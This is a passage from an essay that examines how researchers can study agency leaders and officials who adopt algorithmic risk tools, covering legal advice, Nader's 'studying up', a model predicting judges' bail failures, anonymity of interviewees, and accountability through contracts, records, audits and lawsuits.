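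Attorneys had advised some leaders and developers not to build a new decision-making tool because it would create information that others could use against the agency in a lawsuit. This advice might sometimes stop a harmful tool, but it could just as easily stop a useful one, because it isn't based on how well the tool would serve families. The advice also reflects only the danger that lawsuits pose to the agency, although families can use them to hold an agency accountable. One leader, L03, recalled a lawsuit that had changed how their agency responded to "the different needs of the system".

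Participants disagreed about what to do. L03 wanted to work with legal experts who could explain how existing laws apply to AI development. A frontline worker and a manager of new tools also wanted legal considerations included early. The worker wanted this because child welfare rests on law and policy. Earlier discussions could also teach lawyers what a score can and cannot support before they have to argue about one.

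Another leader, L04, tried to "stay away from the attorneys", believing that they considered only a tool's risks and never its benefit to the family. A director had already blocked L04's child maltreatment tool, ending the project. A developer shared L04's concern that legal and policy considerations would make tools less useful and hold back innovation.

A small German study offers some support for involving lawyers early. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, interviewed six officials at six agencies. Separate units at these agencies check digital projects for data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility, and can veto them. Interviewees often described relations with these units as adversarial, and some narrowed a project before showing it to them. Officials whose project teams included such specialists reported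 smoother approval and more success.

The comparison is loose because all six officials had taken a course that the first author coordinated, German agencies work under different laws, and compliance staff do a different job from attorneys preparing for a lawsuit. Still, it suggests that some of the caution L04 complained about may come from consulting lawyers late, when they can do little except approve or object to a finished plan. Even if consulted earlier, an agency's attorneys would have to protect the agency, so a family would still need someone else to ask whether the tool was fair to them.

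## Whether studying those in power makes agencies accountable

Laura Nader, whose phrase "studying up" the 2024 study borrows, thought people needed to know how powerful institutions worked before they could deal with them. She thought researchers should help them find out.

### Nader's argument and the objections to it

In her 1972 essay *Up the Anthropologist*, Nader complained that anthropologists had studied the poor and the colonised at length but largely neglected the people with power over them. She wanted her colleagues to reverse familiar questions, for example by asking why some people are rich instead of why others are poor.

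Nader based part of her case on democracy, arguing that citizens should have access to the people who make decisions about them. To use that access, they have to know how institutions work, and she thought most Americans knew too little about the ones that affected them most. She argued that anthropologists already described communities in ways managers could use, so they could also describe the managers' institutions for the public.

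Nader's students studied an agency responsible for air pollution in the San Francisco Bay Area. Industry, whose emissions the agency was supposed to control, had the best access to it. Residents who learned this would understand the obstacle they faced, but they would not gain the same access. So even on her argument, citizens need knowledge to hold an agency accountable, but they would also need some way to act on it.

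Nader expected colleagues to object that powerful people are busy, hard to reach and unwilling to be studied. She replied that anthropologists had always struggled to gain access, and that it was odd for them to be timid at home when they had managed it among very hostile communities abroad. She also argued that laws on public information should open government agencies to researchers. Where anthropologists could not live or work alongside the people they studied, they could use interviews and documents.

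Ethics was another worry, because a frank description of an institution might harm the people in it. Nader answered that rules meant to protect private individuals, or communities that hosted the anthropologist, should not automatically cover institutions whose decisions affect the public. The principle is reasonable but harder to apply, since employees can lose their jobs over what a researcher publishes.

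### Predicting what judges will do

In *Studying Up*, Barabas, Doyle and colleagues (2020) applied Nader's argument to research on algorithmic fairness, using pretrial risk assessment as their case. Many US courts use tools that estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again if released before trial, and judges consider the score when deciding on bail. Researchers had mostly asked whether such scores were fair to defendants. Barabas and colleagues instead built a model that predicts when a judge will set unaffordable bail without due process of law. They called this outcome "failure to adhere" to the Constitution, modeled on the "failure to appear" that the usual tools predict.

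The team explains in *The Judicial Risk Assessment Development Process* that, in the jurisdiction it studied, a judge had to make a first decision on bail within 24 hours of arrest. If the defendant was still in jail 24 hours after that decision because they could not pay, the judge had to review the decision. The team therefore counted a failure whenever someone remained in jail on unaffordable bail for more than 48 hours.

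The team did not need judges to agree to interviews, because the courts had already recorded their decisions and how long people stayed in jail. But the courts did not collect the personal details about judges that they collect about defendants, so the team searched the web for judges' ages, marital status and education. It then tested whether such details would predict judges' behaviour as they do defendants'. If a judge objected to being scored on these details, defendants could object for the same reason.

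The team tried several kinds of model and chose the one that best separated failures from other decisions. It scored 79% on a standard measure, meaning it would rate a randomly chosen failure as riskier than a randomly chosen other decision 79% of the time. The team contrasts this with 66.4% for one widely used defendant tool and 65% for another. The comparison is weak because those tools predict different events in different people, and the 65% is an accuracy rate, which is a different statistic.

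The definition of failure is also broad. Court data can show that someone stayed in jail, but the judge may have reviewed the bail properly and left it unchanged. Whether the judge violated the Constitution would depend on what happened at the review. For accountability, the data behind a forecast is more useful than the forecast itself, because judges should answer for decisions they have already made.

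The team did not have to persuade judges, but it still depended on the state for data. It had first obtained the data to study trends in bail decisions, but that study was paused after the state decided that using its own data to ask about judges' behaviour was too politically risky. The team later reused the data for its model. Court data is a public record, but the team found that it can be very hard to obtain. Groups such as Court Watch NYC send volunteers to courtrooms to write down information that courts often refuse to make accessible. Nader's hope that information laws would open institutions to researchers was therefore too optimistic, at least for these courts.

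In *Studying Up Machine Learning Data*, Miceli, Posada and Yang (2021) propose a similar change for research on training data. They say researchers should examine who had the power to decide what a dataset contained and how workers labelled it, as well as looking for bias. They argue that the search for bias treats the fault as technical and distracts from questions such as whether anyone should build the system at all.

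### What the 2023 and 2024 versions claim

Kawakami, Zhu and their coauthors claim less for studying up than Nader did. In their 2024 paper, they argue mainly that it reveals legal, practical and social barriers to better practice, and never explicitly that it will make agencies accountable. They consider decision-makers directly responsible for their decisions, but think agencies cannot remove these barriers alone. They address their recommendations to researchers and policymakers, whereas Nader wanted to inform citizens.

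Accountability was more prominent in the 2023 draft. Its discussion opened with a remark by RD02, the developer who kept asking whom the tools were meant to benefit. RD02 said that without "accountability for the impact of those algorithms on people's lives", researchers relied too much on rules to solve problems.

In the draft, Kawakami and colleagues also called for regulation to help agencies hold vendors accountable. They suggested it could, for example, require companies to disclose how they designed and evaluated a system and what the evaluations found. Such a rule might have given L05's city some of the information that its vendor withheld about the road scores.

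The authors also wanted agencies to have staff whose job was to support responsible AI, and cited Microsoft's "Responsible AI Champs" as a model. People like RD02 were already trying to do this work without a formal role, and colleagues could dismiss their concerns. The authors acknowledged that agencies would need more money and regulatory support to create these roles.

The draft's recommendations started with better conversations among agency staff, then covered regulation and new roles, and ended with participatory methods. The 2024 version puts participatory methods first, and its proposals for government mainly support them. It also omits the draft's suggested disclosure requirement for vendors. This matters for accountability because a disclosure law would bind even unwilling vendors, while agencies can choose whether to use participatory methods. Even the draft's requirement would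 mainly have made vendors answer to agencies, without making agencies answer to the public.

The draft also included a warning, absent from the 2024 text, that people who wanted to improve their agency's use of AI may have been overrepresented among the participants. The draft attributes the criticisms of federal guidance to "L05/L06", apparently a pair of leaders, while the 2024 text attributes them to L05 alone.

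### What anonymity costs

People can hold an agency accountable only if they know which agency it is. A resident of L05's city could read about the road scores without realising they were about their own streets. Bay Area residents, by contrast, could have taken the students' findings to the air pollution agency and demanded an answer.

Naming the agencies would have had drawbacks too. A manager might not admit to avoiding the agency's attorneys if the study were going to name the agency. The promise of anonymity may also have helped persuade agencies to take part, and the study needed their agreement.

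Other powerful people have wanted the same protection. For *Levers of Power in the Field of AI* (2025), Mackenzie, Punj and colleagues gave questionnaires to 12 decision-makers in government, business, universities and civil society. Most chose to remain anonymous, so the researchers anonymised everyone and presented their real answers under fictional identities. One public servant who worked on AI policy still declined to answer most of the questions, for "ethical, political, safety, and security reasons".

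Researchers can sometimes name an institution without naming the people who spoke to them. In *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 23 judges and other criminal justice officials in Pennsylvania and found that judges overwhelmingly ignored a new risk assessment tool for sentencing. Because Pruss named the state, legislators there could ask why it had introduced a tool that judges did not use. Keeping interviewees anonymous would be harder in a study of a single agency, where colleagues might easily work out which director had blocked a particular tool.

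The earlier study of call screeners by Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues named its agency, Allegheny County, so readers can connect those frontline workers' conduct with a particular employer. They cannot do this for the leaders in the 2024 study. When research on powerful people depends on their consent, it can end up protecting their institutions more than research on their subordinates does.

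### Whether the interviews excuse leaders

Leaders may describe themselves favourably even when they are anonymous. In much of what they told Kawakami and colleagues, they attributed the obstacles to secretive vendors, unrealistic federal guidance or workers who misunderstand AI. These constraints can be real and still serve as excuses. L05's city could not make its vendor explain the road scores, but it had bought the system without securing a right to an explanation. Other cities could give staff the power to refuse such products, as Rebecca's city did.

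The focus on power relations adds to this risk. If an agency's decision results from pressures within, above and below it, readers may conclude that nobody in particular is responsible. Kawakami and colleagues partly guard against this by stating that decision-makers bear direct responsibility, but the interviews contain much more about what constrained leaders than about what they could have done differently.

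Researchers may also depend on the people they study. Diana Forsythe, an anthropologist who did fieldwork among AI developers, wrote about this in an essay collected in *Studying Those Who Study Us*. The scientists she studied could also be her colleagues or employers, so she could not make the traditional assumption that anthropologists have more power than the people they study. *Studying Up from the Margins*, an article in *Medical Anthropology Quarterly*, describes the related difficulty of trying to enter closed institutions while working within academic hierarchies.

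Researchers who hope to return to an agency have some reason to be tactful about it. Kawakami and colleagues thank the agencies and hope such collaborations will become more common, but they still published findings unflattering to leaders, including the gap between frontline workers' concerns and how leaders explained those concerns.

Interviewing leaders is still useful despite these problems, mainly because documents leave out much of how leaders reach decisions. A public report probably wouldn't mention that a director blocked L04's child maltreatment tool after thinking about their own family's experience. If an agency never deploys a tool, the public may not even learn that it existed. Attorneys' advice against building a tool is usually confidential.

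Esthappan (2025) interviewed judges in four large US criminal courts for *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* and found that they used risk scores strategically to manage conflicting institutional pressures. Court data might show how often a judge departed from the scores, but not why.

Researchers are less likely to be misled by self-serving accounts if they compare them with other people's, as Kawakami and colleagues recommend. A senator who answered the questionnaire from Mackenzie and colleagues uses a similar check with interest groups, asking each group who disagrees with it and discounting its views if it fails to mention a major objection. Researchers could ask agency leaders the same question and then interview the people they name.

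### Contracts, records, audits and lawsuits

People who want to hold an agency accountable have other sources of evidence, some of which do not depend on the agency's goodwill. A contract sets out what a vendor promised and what the agency is entitled to know. In the road case, it would show whether the city had any right to the explanation it wanted. But residents usually cannot enforce a city's contract, and the contract would not show why officials accepted its terms.

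Public records can link decisions to named institutions and officials. Kellogg Insight, a publication of Northwestern University's business school, reports that 18 scholars used federal court records to study requests from low-income litigants to waive their court fees. Judges handled these requests very inconsistently, even within the same district. Few members of the public could repeat the study, because the federal records system charges ten cents a page for most documents, and the scholars needed a grant to get the data.

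Records can also help show what officials do with a risk score. The Data Collaborative for Justice's *Release Assessment Report* (2025) examined how closely New York City judges followed a pretrial tool. The tool recommends releasing a defendant without bail or supervision, considering all options, or not releasing the defendant on those terms. This kind of comparison can identify departures from the recommendations, but a departure may reflect good or bad judgement. The completeness of records also depends on the people who keep them, as Pandey and Saxena found when they looked for families' objections in Allegheny's documents.

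An audit can test a leader's claims. For example, an auditor with the model and the family's data could have checked L04's belief about how the blocked tool would have scored the director's family. However, an audit of a tool may miss how people use it. In *Fairness Deconstructed*, Movva (2021) argues that even a fair risk score does not guarantee a fair bail decision, and cites a Kentucky study that found judges did not always use the scores and used them in different ways when they did. An audit could also miss the problem RD02 raised, because a model can predict an outcome accurately even if the agency chose that outcome for its own benefit. Auditors also need data, which the agency or vendor often controls.

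Lawsuits put the most direct pressure on agencies. They can compel officials to produce internal documents and answer questions under oath, and a court can order an agency to change its conduct. L03's agency changed how it worked after a lawsuit. But someone must have a legal claim and the means to pursue it, and a court may find that a harmful decision was lawful. The prospect of being sued can also discourage agencies from creating evidence, as when the attorneys advised against building new tools.

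Interviews can help people use these other routes, because readers learn from them what to look for. A council member who reads about the road scores can check whether their own city's contracts include a right to an explanation. An auditor who reads RD02's complaint can ask who chose the outcome that a model predicts, and why. But the agencies in the study are anonymous, so outsiders cannot ask them these questions or find out whether they have changed anything since the interviews.
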